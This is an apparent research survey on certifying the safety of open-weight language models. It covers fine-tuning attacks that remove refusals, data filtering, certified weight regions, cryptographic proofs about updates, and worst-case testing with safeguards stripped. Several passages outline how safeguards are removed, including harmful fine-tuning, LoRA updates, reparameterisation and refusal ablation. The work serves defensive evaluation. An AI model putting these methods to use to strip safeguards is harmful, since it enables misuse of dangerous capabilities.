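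A defence could pass all these checks and still fail against an attacker who trains for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility. It surveyed fifteen defences and found two strategies. Some defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let the attack proceed but try to make it ruin the model. CTRAP, for example, simulates one step of harmful training and teaches the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message.

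They built each of six of the defences into four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each defended model with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, once at each of three learning rates. Fine-tuning made the model more harmful in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.37 on the 0-to-1 scale that TamperBench uses. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528.

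The defence VAA held on one model, Zephyr, keeping its harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, although the defended model was noticeably less capable from the start. On another model, Qwen3-8B, VAA partly failed, but the attack also cut the model's general ability from 0.46 to 0.26, making it less useful to the attacker. Each run used a single random seed. Zloczower and colleagues point out that three passes through the data is a limited attack, so they cannot say whether VAA would hold on Zephyr under longer fine-tuning.

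Casper and colleagues describe a general pattern in which papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while tests by outsiders find that the best methods withstand around several hundred training steps. Part of this apparent gap may come from comparing examples with steps. Some of the attacks on TAR used 64 examples per step, so 300 such steps would cover 19,200 examples. But the retests of RepNoise and TAR show that much of the gap is real, because the outsiders ran nearly the same attacks as the designers.

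### Filtering the training data

If later training tends to hide knowledge without removing it, a developer can try to prevent the model from learning it in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text per model. The models had the same design, but for some of them the team removed text related to biological threats from the training data.

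The filter had two stages. The team first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A text search then kept every training document that contained fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92 percent of the main training data. The remaining documents went to a small classifier, which estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the team discarded those above a threshold. The classifier used 0.83 percent of the computation needed to train the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

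A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the search had flagged, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of training, including harmless scientific text. A looser version used the classifier only for the final phase. The filtered models performed as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, though O'Brien and colleagues warn that losing so much text may have effects that standard tests do not detect.

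Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original biology questions in WMDP, so the team dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second version of the test, in which the model rated each possible answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version.

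The team attacked the models by fine-tuning them for two passes over the same 24,453 biology documents, a total of 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. Two runs changed all the weights and two used LoRA. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end, and O'Brien and colleagues reported a more than tenfold advantage over methods applied after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking. The filtered models therefore passed the check that RepNoise and TAR had failed, which indicates that they lacked the knowledge.

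The main limit of filtering is that a model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When they put the relevant summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences survived fine-tuning combined with a summary in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. Casper and colleagues consider the question open. Human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their field, and a model with expert knowledge may have the same advantage over a model without it. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

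Developers also have to filter the data before the most expensive part of training. They cannot add filtering to an existing model, and may discover only after the training run that the filter was too weak.

### Is this much resistance enough?

The attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two GPUs. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates the cost at about $200. Casper and colleagues suggest that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A criminal group could easily afford either sum. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

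They are more hopeful that suitable text will be hard to find. The WMDP documents and exam together cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. This argument is reasonable for the first attacker, who has to assemble the collection, but it is weaker once a collection exists, and researchers can already apply for access to the WMDP documents.

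Two studies from late 2026 suggest that developers could make safeguards even harder to undo by fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training data and periodically ran training backwards on the unwanted subject during pretraining, using medical knowledge as the test case. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. The method makes the model somewhat worse at predicting other text, but this trade-off improved as the models grew.

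*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that process protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The models had 35 million to 3 billion weights, and here too, the larger the model, the harder it was to restore the missing ability by fine-tuning. That is encouraging, but the largest language models have hundreds of times more weights, and nobody knows whether the trend continues that far.

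A third paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), questions the measurements themselves. It re-examines the *Deep Ignorance* models and reports that changing the unfiltered model's parameterisation can, with little effort, make it look as resistant as the filtered one. Changing the parameterisation means expressing the same calculation with different weights. In a simplified model, multiplying the input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same answer as multiplying it by 200 and then by 0.03, but a fine-tuning step of a given size has a very different effect in the second case. The altered model still has all its knowledge of biology; it just learns more slowly under a standard attack.

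The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance once an attacker takes parameterisation into account. If that holds up, the 10,000-step figure reflects one way of training the filtered model and is weak evidence of what the model lacks. The findings that filtered models scored at chance before any attack and that harmless fine-tuning failed to revive the knowledge still stand. But an assessor could no longer treat a high step count as evidence that the knowledge is hard to put back. The same doubt applies to the other two studies from 2026 until someone repeats them with attacks of this kind.

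### Knowledge and dispositions

Even the favourable results apply only to some dangers. Other researchers have filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of training data, and some of the resulting models resisted certain jailbreaks less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such family of models and found that the filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. They suggest that precise technical facts come from a small share of documents, which a filter can find. A model needs no precise knowledge to insult people or go along with a harmful request, so it can pick up a willingness to do so even from filtered text.

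On this account, filtering cannot support a certificate that a model will refuse harmful requests. A developer could filter out virology and still release a model that, after five steps of fine-tuning, will write threatening letters on request. Hacking is a harder case for filtering because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the abilities for which the value of filtering is still unknown.

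Filtering technical knowledge out of training data doesn't always work either. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that it was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the filter matter, but developers seldom publish how much text they removed or how much computing they used to remove it. They also cite evidence that filtering fails for narrow scientific topics, as opposed to whole fields. An assessor therefore could not base a rating on a developer's statement that it filtered its data, and somebody would have to attack the finished model to find out whether the filtering worked.

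The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks curating training data and auditing with full access to the weights as the two most important techniques for open-weight models. The institute, whose staff worked on *Deep Ignorance*, adds that no current technique offers a hard guarantee.

### The contents of a resistance rating

Testers rate burglary-resistant safes by the tools and time an expert would need to break in. Qi and colleagues recommend equally specific claims for models. The experiments suggest that a rating for an open-weight model would have to include five things.

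A rating should first say which kinds of modification the testers tried, because TAR resisted many forms of full fine-tuning but failed against LoRA. It should say whether they tried both, whether they changed the parameterisation, and whether they combined fine-tuning with documents in the prompt. It should also list the methods they left out. People can weaken safeguards by deleting some of a model's weights or by merging it with another model, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have not yet seriously tried such methods against tamper-resistant models.

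The budget needs units that readers can compare. "Ten thousand steps" means little without the number of tokens per step, and GPU-hours or money would be clearer to a buyer. The budget should also cover the search for good settings and the number of repeated runs. The rating should report the most damaging run instead of the average.

The data available to an attacker can matter more than computing power. A model's safeguards might withstand fine-tuning on public web pages alone but fail after fine-tuning on a curated collection of papers. A rating should specify which data the testers used and whether outsiders can get it.

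A certificate has to give two figures for lost usefulness. The first is how much the defence reduced the model's usefulness before any attack, since a buyer would not want a model that gives nonsensical answers about microbiology. The second is how much ability an attacked model may lose before the attack counts as a failure, which TamperBench set at 10 percent.

The last item is the tester, who should be independent of the defence's designers and free to invent attacks against it. Zloczower and colleagues add that the tester should also attack an undefended model in the same way, as a control to show that the attack works.

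An honest certifier would give the *Deep Ignorance* models a fairly modest rating. The certifier would report that, in the developers' own tests, the models' biology scores stayed below those of an unfiltered model after fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens from a named collection, which took about 34 GPU-hours. The certifier would also report that the models offer no such protection when the user supplies the source text. A company choosing a model to adapt for its own product could use that information, because ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident. A government worried about a determined group with a few hundred dollars would learn that the safeguard is probably not enough.

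The rating would go out of date as attacks improve, as any test of a fixed file does. O'Brien and colleagues say that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave. Within fourteen months of their publication, the paper on parameterisation had cast doubt on their step count.

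## What can be proved about every modified version of a model

A resistance rating goes out of date because it depends on which attacks the testers tried. A mathematical proof covers every case within its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Researchers have begun to prove statements about many modified versions of a model at once, but so far only for small models and only for modifications that stay within a set limit.

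### From one set of weights to many

Let θ stand for the full list of a model's weights, and P(θ) for the statement "the model with weights θ meets the standard". A test supports P(θ) for one θ. A certificate that survives modification needs a stronger statement:

P(θ′) holds for every θ′ in R

Here R is the set of all weights that a modifier can reach. Anyone who has downloaded a model can change any number in the file to any other, so for them R contains every possible setting of the weights. With some of those settings, the model complies with almost every harmful request, as the fine-tuned Llama models did. The statement is therefore false, and better testing cannot make it true. A theorem can hold only for a smaller R, limited by either the modifier's effort or how far the weights move.

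Most research on proving things about neural networks examines whether a fixed model stays safe when its input changes slightly. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) instead considers whether any combination of weights, each within a permitted range, makes the network unsafe. A certifier has to prove that no such combination exists, since an attacker needs only one.

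### Proofs about an attacker's effort

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, which cast doubt on the step counts for filtered models, also defines what a proven step count would be. The certifier specifies a family of attacks and the loss at which an attack counts as successful. The certificate is a number B, calculated from the released model, such that no attack in the family succeeds in fewer than B training steps. Unlike a measured step count, B would also hold for attacks in the family that nobody had tried.

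The paper proves that nobody can calculate a useful B just from how much information a model contains about the harmful task. Its counterexample is a model with one weight, a. The input x is 1 or −1, the right answer is x, and the model answers a·x. The developer releases it with a = 0, so it always answers 0, which contains no information about the right answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One training step with a step size of 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then always right. A model with no information about a task can therefore recover it quickly. The paper concludes that a guarantee also needs assumptions about how the attack's training proceeds.

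Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied one such assumption in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. Training must take small steps where the loss curves sharply, so a developer can slow fine-tuning by increasing the curvature. They built a method that does this without changing the model's answers, and proved that it slows ordinary fine-tuning. They then proved that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore the original speed, with effort that grows only linearly with the size of the model. The result applies to a broad class of methods that work by slowing training.

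Rosati and colleagues still see a use for such methods against accidental misuse. But their method slows all fine-tuning, including harmless work such as a business adapting the model to its own documents. Adaptation is one of the main reasons to choose an open-weight model.

### A region of safe weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, limit how far the weights move instead. They start with a score φ(θ, x, y), which is high when a model with weights θ violates the requirement on an input x with correct response y. For refusals, φ could be 1 if the model complies with a harmful request and 0 if it refuses. A locally invariant domain is a connected region T of possible weights that contains the original θ and satisfies

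E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

E is the average over the population of inputs the certificate covers, and δ is the highest average violation allowed. A standard requiring 95 percent refusals corresponds to δ = 0.05.

If the original model passes, the region {θ}, which contains only the original weights, qualifies, but certifying it certifies only one file. If the original model fails, no region qualifies, because every region must contain θ. The practical task is to find the largest region that can be proved safe.

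For example, suppose a model has two weights, w = (2, 1), and refuses an input x when w·x is above 0. The harmful inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which score 2 and 3, so the model refuses both. If a modifier lowers each weight by r, the scores fall to 2 − r and 3 − 2r. Both stay above 0 if r is less than 1.5, and raising a weight never lowers a score. Every change of less than 1.5 per weight is therefore safe, and the certified region is a square in which the first weight lies between 0.5 and 3.5 and the second between −0.5 and 2.5.

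Updating the weights to (0.8, 0.2) changes them by 1.2 and 0.8, so the model stays certified without a new test. Its scores are 0.8 and 1. Updating the weights to (1, −1.2) instead changes the second weight by 2.2, which puts the model outside the certified region. It then scores −0.2 on the harmful request (1, 1), so it complies with that request.

A model outside the region can still be safe. The weights (5, 1) are outside the square but score 5 and 6. The certificate doesn't cover them, so somebody would have to test that model separately. The certificate also doesn't cover harmful inputs that the certifier left out. The original model refuses (0, 1), with a score of 1. After an update to (1, −0.4), which is inside the square, the model scores −0.4 on that input and complies.

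Someone modifying the model can keep the certificate by training in any way and then moving the weights back to the nearest point in the certified region. If the region has a separate range for each weight, this means clipping each weight to its range. The update (1, −1.2) would become (1, −0.49), which scores 1 and 0.51. The guarantee does not depend on the training data or method, so it would hold even for harmless-looking data that would otherwise have weakened the refusals.

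Unlike a certificate tied to a file's hash, one that specifies a permitted range for each weight could also cover slightly altered files. If compression rounded every weight to a value within its range, the compressed model would remain certified. The developer would have to publish the range for every weight, in a file about as large as the model.

### Finding a region in a real network

In a network with many layers, nobody can work out the safe changes by hand. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead use interval arithmetic, giving each weight a range and calculating, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each number in the network could take. If the worst possible outputs meet the requirement, every combination of weights within those ranges does too. The calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally. A search program uses it to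 widen the ranges as far as the requirement allows.

The calculated ranges are wider than the true ones because interval arithmetic treats related numbers as if they were independent. Suppose a network copies a value between 1 and 3, and a later layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. These errors grow with the depth and width of the network, so the certifiable region shrinks. The team warns that in deep networks this region may allow almost no change to the early layers.

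The average violation also has to be estimated from a sample of inputs. For a score between 0 and 1, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues require the measured violation to be below δ by at least

√( ln(1/β) / 2N )

where N is the number of inputs and β is the accepted chance of a wrong certificate. With the 500 requests from the imaginary refusal test and β = 0.05, this margin is 5.5 percentage points. The standard allows only 5 percent of requests to fail, so even a perfect result would not be enough. If the worst-case failure rate in the region were 2 percent, the certifier would need about 1,700 requests. Sharper formulas would need fewer. They would still assume that the requests are a random sample from a fixed population, while a malicious user searches for the requests that work.

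The experiments used networks much smaller than a chat model. One network, with two convolutional layers of 8 channels each and a final layer, learned to recognise handwritten digits one pair at a time. After each pair, the team calculated a region of weight values that guaranteed a minimum accuracy on what the network had already learned, and kept later training inside it. This restriction could leave the network little room to learn anything new. In one test it reached only 20 percent accuracy on its second task. Accuracy rose to 73 percent when the team used examples from that task to choose which 82.5 percent of the weights to freeze. A developer who publishes a model does not have examples of what each user will want to teach it.

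For larger models, the team certified only a small classifier on top. In one experiment, they took embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) from language models by OpenAI, Alibaba and other companies, and trained a single layer to detect hate speech from them. They then calculated a safe region for that layer and retrained it on five other collections of hate speech. The method guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original collection, sometimes with no loss of accuracy on the new one. The language models themselves stayed fixed, whereas fine-tuning a chat model normally changes the model's own layers. The guarantee also applied to classifying text, not to refusing requests.

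*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applied the same method to programs that choose actions. In one experiment, a program learned to cross a four-by-four grid without falling into holes in the ice, and was then retrained in three different ways on a grid with the holes in different places. All three retrained programs mastered the new grid, but their results on the original grid differed. After ordinary retraining, the program avoided unsafe moves in 10 percent of attempts and never reached the goal. A common method that discourages changes to important weights raised the share of safe attempts to 60 percent. With a certified region, every attempt was safe and 90 percent reached the goal.

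This guarantee needed no margin for sampling error, because the team could list every square from which some move led into a hole. Nobody can list every harmful request that could be written in ordinary language. The proof also assumes that the program always takes its highest-rated action, whereas chat models usually pick each token partly at random.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) bounds how much fine-tuning can change a language model's refusals, but the bound relies on an assumption that only experiments can support. The paper assumes that researchers have identified the circuit, or group of internal components, that produces the refusals. During fine-tuning, an added penalty called the anchor loss discourages changes to that circuit. If the anchor loss stays at or below ε, the average probability of refusing harmful requests changes by at most C√ε, where C is a constant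 that depends on the model and the circuit. If C were 1, guaranteeing a change of at most one percentage point would require an anchor loss of no more than 0.0001. The theorem fails if the model can also lose its refusals through components outside the circuit, and the paper uses experiments to argue that it has found the right circuit.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes verifiable mathematical boundaries as promising for open-weight models, but says researchers have not yet demonstrated them at the scale of the most advanced models.

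### Proving that an update obeyed a limit

If someone who modifies a model publishes the new weights, anyone can subtract the original ones and check the size of each change. But a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its own service may want to keep its weights secret. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) proposes cryptographic proofs for this situation.

The original developer publishes a commitment to the base weights, and the modifier publishes one to the new weights. A commitment is a short string that ties its maker to particular weights without revealing them. For each matrix of weights, the modifier then proves one of three statements about Δ, the new matrix minus the old one:

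- The change is small. The square root of the sum of its squared entries is at most ε.
- The change is low-rank. It is the product of two thin matrices, as in LoRA, with an inner dimension of at most r.
- The change is sparse. At most k weights differ.

The proofs are zero-knowledge, so the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

The low-rank proof turns the matrix of weight changes into a polynomial. For example, a change with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1, and its polynomial is 1 + 2Y + 2X + 4XY, which equals (1 + 2X)(1 + 2Y). The modifier commits to the two factors, and the verifier then picks a random point, such as X = 3 and Y = 5. Both sides equal 77, so the check passes. If the last entry of the matrix were 5 instead of 4, the rank would be 2 and the polynomial would equal 92 at that point. No pair of factors could match this polynomial everywhere, so a check at a random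 point would almost certainly fail. For matrices of up to 4,096 by 4,096, the chance of missing a violation is below 1 in 2²⁴³.

Shang and colleagues tested a prototype on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, after fine-tuning it with rank-8 LoRA. The combined proof was 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the full list of changes. The modifier took about 6 minutes to produce the proof on one processor core, and the verifier took 10.5 milliseconds to check it. When the team tightened the limit to rank 4, the verifier rejected all 48 matrices that LoRA had changed. The prototype simulated part of the cryptography, so these figures are estimates for a finished system.

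Most of that proof depends on a theorem whose argument is wrong. To show that a change is small, the modifier adds up all the individual changes with random plus and minus signs, repeats this m times, and proves that every total is below a threshold. The paper cites a correct inequality showing that a small change rarely gives a large total. But soundness requires that a change over the limit will probably give at least one large total. The paper infers this from the same inequality, which doesn't imply it, and the full proof in the appendix repeats the mistake.

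Changing a single weight gives a counterexample to the theorem, under which changes above about 1.35ε should almost always fail. With the paper's settings of m = 40 and an error rate of 0.005, the threshold is 4.4ε. If only one weight changes, by 4ε, every total is either 4ε or −4ε, so the change always passes. One of the paper's experiments also conflicts with its formula. The verifier reportedly rejected 498 of 500 changes of size 1.5ε spread evenly over a matrix, but with a threshold of 4.4ε it should have rejected only about 13 percent.

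A different standard inequality still supports a weaker guarantee for this method. With the same settings, a change larger than about 7.1ε would fail the test at least 99.5 percent of the time. To enforce a limit of ε, an assessor would have to set the test's limit about seven times lower, and many honest updates might then fail.

Proofs of small change account for 1.6 of the 1.7 megabytes in the GPT-2 test. The low-rank proofs, which do not use the faulty theorem, took up 106 kilobytes and needed about 1 millisecond to check and 1.4 minutes to produce. But they require an exact match. A modifier who adds a LoRA adapter to the original weights and rounds the result to 16 bits would usually fail, because the rounding errors do not have low rank.

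The paper also claims that if changes have no such structure, and the only rule is that at most a fixed share of a model's n weights may differ, the length of any proof must grow at least in proportion to n. For a large model, the proof would then be about as long as a list of the weights. The argument compares the proof to a message between two people who each hold one version of the model and want to know whether the versions differ in few places or in at least three times as many.

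That argument has two gaps. First, the sender has to produce the proof from one version, but the proof system requires both. Second, the two people could answer the question with a short message, by comparing a few hundred randomly chosen weights.

Even if the bound holds, it covers only proofs that would resist a cheat with unlimited computing power. Ordinary cryptographic proofs need to resist only cheats with limited computing power, so they can be much shorter. The paper's comparison includes a general-purpose proof of only 192 bytes, but producing it for one large matrix took about 11 hours. In practice, the modifier's computing time may be a greater obstacle than the length of the proof.

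Other systems prove how a modifier trained the model. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves that a LoRA training run was computed correctly, without revealing the weights or the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves that the new weights came from a public starting model, a declared training program and a dataset that the modifier had committed to in advance. An assessor could use such a proof to confirm that a company trained on the data it had submitted for approval. But the model could still have lost its refusals, since training on harmless instructions weakened them in most of the models that Cao and colleagues tested.

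### Limits on weights and limits on behaviour

A change can satisfy a limit on its form and still remove a model's refusals. In the two-weight example, changing only the first weight from 2 to −2 gives scores of −2 and −1, so the model complies with both harmful requests. The modifier could prove that this change was sparse, since it altered one weight, and that it had rank 1. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to remove nearly all the refusals from a real model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, and a proof that their update had low rank would have been correct.

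Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, show how little a low-rank form restricts a model if the rank is high enough. For simple fully connected networks, and under a mild assumption, they prove that LoRA can turn a model into any smaller target model if

rank ≥ width of the model × (depth of the target ÷ depth of the model)

An update of rank 100 could make a network 1,000 units wide and 50 layers deep imitate any smaller network of 5 layers. For transformers, the design behind current language models, the required rank is half the embedding size, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. An embedding size of 4,096 would require a rank of 2,048, far above the rank of 8 that many users choose. The theorem does not show that a rank-8 update can produce every possible behaviour. But removing refusals is a much smaller change than turning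 one model into another, and the experiments show that low-rank updates are enough to do it.

A limit on the size of an update relates more closely to behaviour. If a model's outputs change by at most L for each unit of change in the weights, an update of size ε changes them by at most Lε. In the two-weight example, any change with a total size below 2 preserves both refusals. Shang and colleagues mention this bound but warn that in practice it can greatly overestimate the change in outputs. They also say that their proofs do not guarantee harmless behaviour and should accompany tests of what the model does.

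The two lines of research could be combined. If a certifier had calculated a region of safe weights, a modifier could prove that a secret update kept the weights inside it, and the verifier would then know something about the model's behaviour. Neither paper does this. It would require a certified region for a whole language model, and the region would have to be large enough to allow useful fine-tuning. Nobody has produced one.

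### Who would use these proofs

A malicious downloader does not have to stay in a certified region. The guarantee holds only if training includes an extra step that clips the weights, and someone who wants to remove the refusals can skip that step. They also have no reason to produce a proof about the update. Shang and colleagues design their system for an untrustworthy modifier, but a verifier can reject only a model that someone submits, and rejection does not stop the modifier from running the model privately or sharing it. A missing proof is not evidence of bad intent, since almost no harmless derivative has one.

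The developer can keep the weights within a region only while it controls the training. A company that offers fine-tuning of a closed model could clip every customer's update before serving it, whether or not the customer agreed. With an open-weight model, clipping is up to the person who downloads it.

These certificates could therefore help modifiers who want to show that they complied. A bank that adapts an open-weight model might use one to satisfy its own auditors without repeating every test after each update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest similar roles for certificates in the terms of use for published models and in medical device regulation, which already allows some changes planned in advance. A service that keeps its weights secret would also have to show that it runs the model described in the proof, because the commitment identifies a set of weights but doesn't show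 that the company's servers have loaded them.

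## Testing a model with its safeguards removed before release

A certifier who expects people to strip a model's safeguards can remove them first and test what is left. The certificate then makes a different claim: even without its safeguards, and after further training for harm, the model adds little to what people can already do. As an inequality, the claim is

C ≤ B + m

Here C is the highest score on tests of dangerous ability that the testers can reach by modifying the model, B is the highest score people can already reach with other models and tools, and m is a margin the certifier accepts as small. Measuring C is called worst-case evaluation. To make the claim false, someone would have to make the model more capable than the testers did. Fine-tuning that only removes refusals cannot do this, because the testers had already removed them when they measured C.

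*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that no existing mechanism evaluates a model's derivatives before use. Testing the model with its safeguards removed can also cover these derivatives. A certificate based on this worst case applies to all of them as long as none is more dangerous than the version the testers built.

The comparison with B is a judgement of marginal risk. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines this as how much releasing an open-weight model would raise or lower a risk compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. A very capable model can therefore pass if an equally capable one is already available.

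### What refusals hide

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, built software that removes a model's refusals and measures the safety gap. Ideally they would have used realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be a security risk. They multiplied two other measurements instead:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

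Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right on WMDP, the multiple-choice exam used in the unlearning experiments. The software counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, so even a model that would refuse to answer can be scored. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests the model answers, measured on a new set of 1,111 requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The safety gap is the difference between accuracy multiplied by compliance with safeguards and the same product without them.

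The team removed refusals in two ways: fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and refusal ablation, which needs no training. Refusal ablation finds the direction in which a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, then edits the weights so that they add nothing to the activations in that direction.

On biology, accuracy rose from about 55 percent for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion weights, to about 85 percent for the largest, with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5 percent in most of the original models to as much as 95 percent. At 95 percent compliance, accuracy multiplied by compliance would be 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. At 5 percent, it would be below 0.05 for both. The gap between scores with and without safeguards grew with model size in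 the Qwen 2.5 family too. A tester who left the safeguards in place would have missed this trend, because the original models' scores stayed roughly constant.

The product is a rough measure. It can be too high because a model may know the harmless facts in WMDP and still answer a dangerous request badly. A model that knew nothing but complied with everything would score about 0.25 by guessing. The product can also be too low if the testers damage the model while removing its safeguards. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, with smaller losses in larger models, while refusal ablation left it about the same.

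The safety gap measures how much a test of the released version would miss. A large gap does not by itself mean a large marginal risk, and a model that never refused anything would have no gap but could still be the most dangerous model available. For the certificate, the assessor needs the model's score without safeguards and a comparison with other models.

### Why testers should change the weights

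Testers could search for prompts that get past the safeguards without changing the weights. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue that this finds only a lower bound on the worst behaviour, since nobody can try every prompt. They compare tampering to designing buildings to bear several times their expected load.

The researchers tested the idea on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been trained to unlearn hazardous biology. They ran five prompting attacks and six kinds of tampering against each version and measured how much the biology score recovered. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompting attack on 64 of the 65 versions, with no more than 16 training steps. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute then tried a prompting attack that the rest of the team had not seen,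 and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

Tampering results also help with closed models. Adding them to prompting results improved predictions of how a model would fare against the worst prompts, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

Tampering does not give a guaranteed upper bound, although the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes it as giving tighter upper bounds. The private attack did better on five versions, and all 65 versions came from one fairly small model. On the original Llama model, which had not undergone unlearning, the best prompting attack scored 75 percent and the best tampering attack scored 71 percent. An assessor should use both kinds of attack and report the higher score.

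### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The most detailed published test of this kind is OpenAI's test of its own model, gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker who has expert staff, harmful training data and at least a million dollars' worth of GPU time, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI trained the model further with its own reinforcement learning system, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes.

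In one stage, the team rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while general ability stayed about the same. The team then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it practised with a web browser on public and internal question sets, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, it practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

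One comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High", its internal threshold for serious risk. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what a person might get from the released version with jailbreaks. The other comparisons were with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

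The fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss compared with them as follows:

| Test | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is seldom written down | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
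| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Four outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on five simulated networks, without hints | Both scored zero | Not compared |

Removing the safeguards mattered on the long-answer test, where the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20 percent. On debugging protocols, the fine-tuned version scored below the experts even after training aimed at that skill.

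Training for cybersecurity made little difference. The small gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error, and three other techniques added no more than four percentage points. Most of the model's failures were general, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. An attacker could also run the model repeatedly on the same challenge, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical against software on the attacker's own computer, but could expose the attacker on a live system.

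The team gave gpt-oss extra training but lacked the capacity to do the same for the other open-weight models. That training would probably have raised the other models' worst-case scores, so the comparison likely overstated the relative risk of gpt-oss. When gpt-oss was tested without fine-tuning or browsing, at least one other model scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. The team concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what was already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model in August 2025.

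Tests like these would be a good basis for a certificate, but the study by Wallace and colleagues is not one, because the company that wanted to release the model also ran most of the tests and judged the result. The researchers kept the training details and the altered weights private, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking how hard they tried to make the model dangerous.

### Tests since gpt-oss

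Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, has since published a second example. In July 2026 it released Inkling, which has 975 billion weights, and a smaller model, Inkling-Small. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested those versions on weapons and hacking. The company found no help for an attacker beyond what existing open-weight models offered. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, one of them on weapons and cybersecurity.

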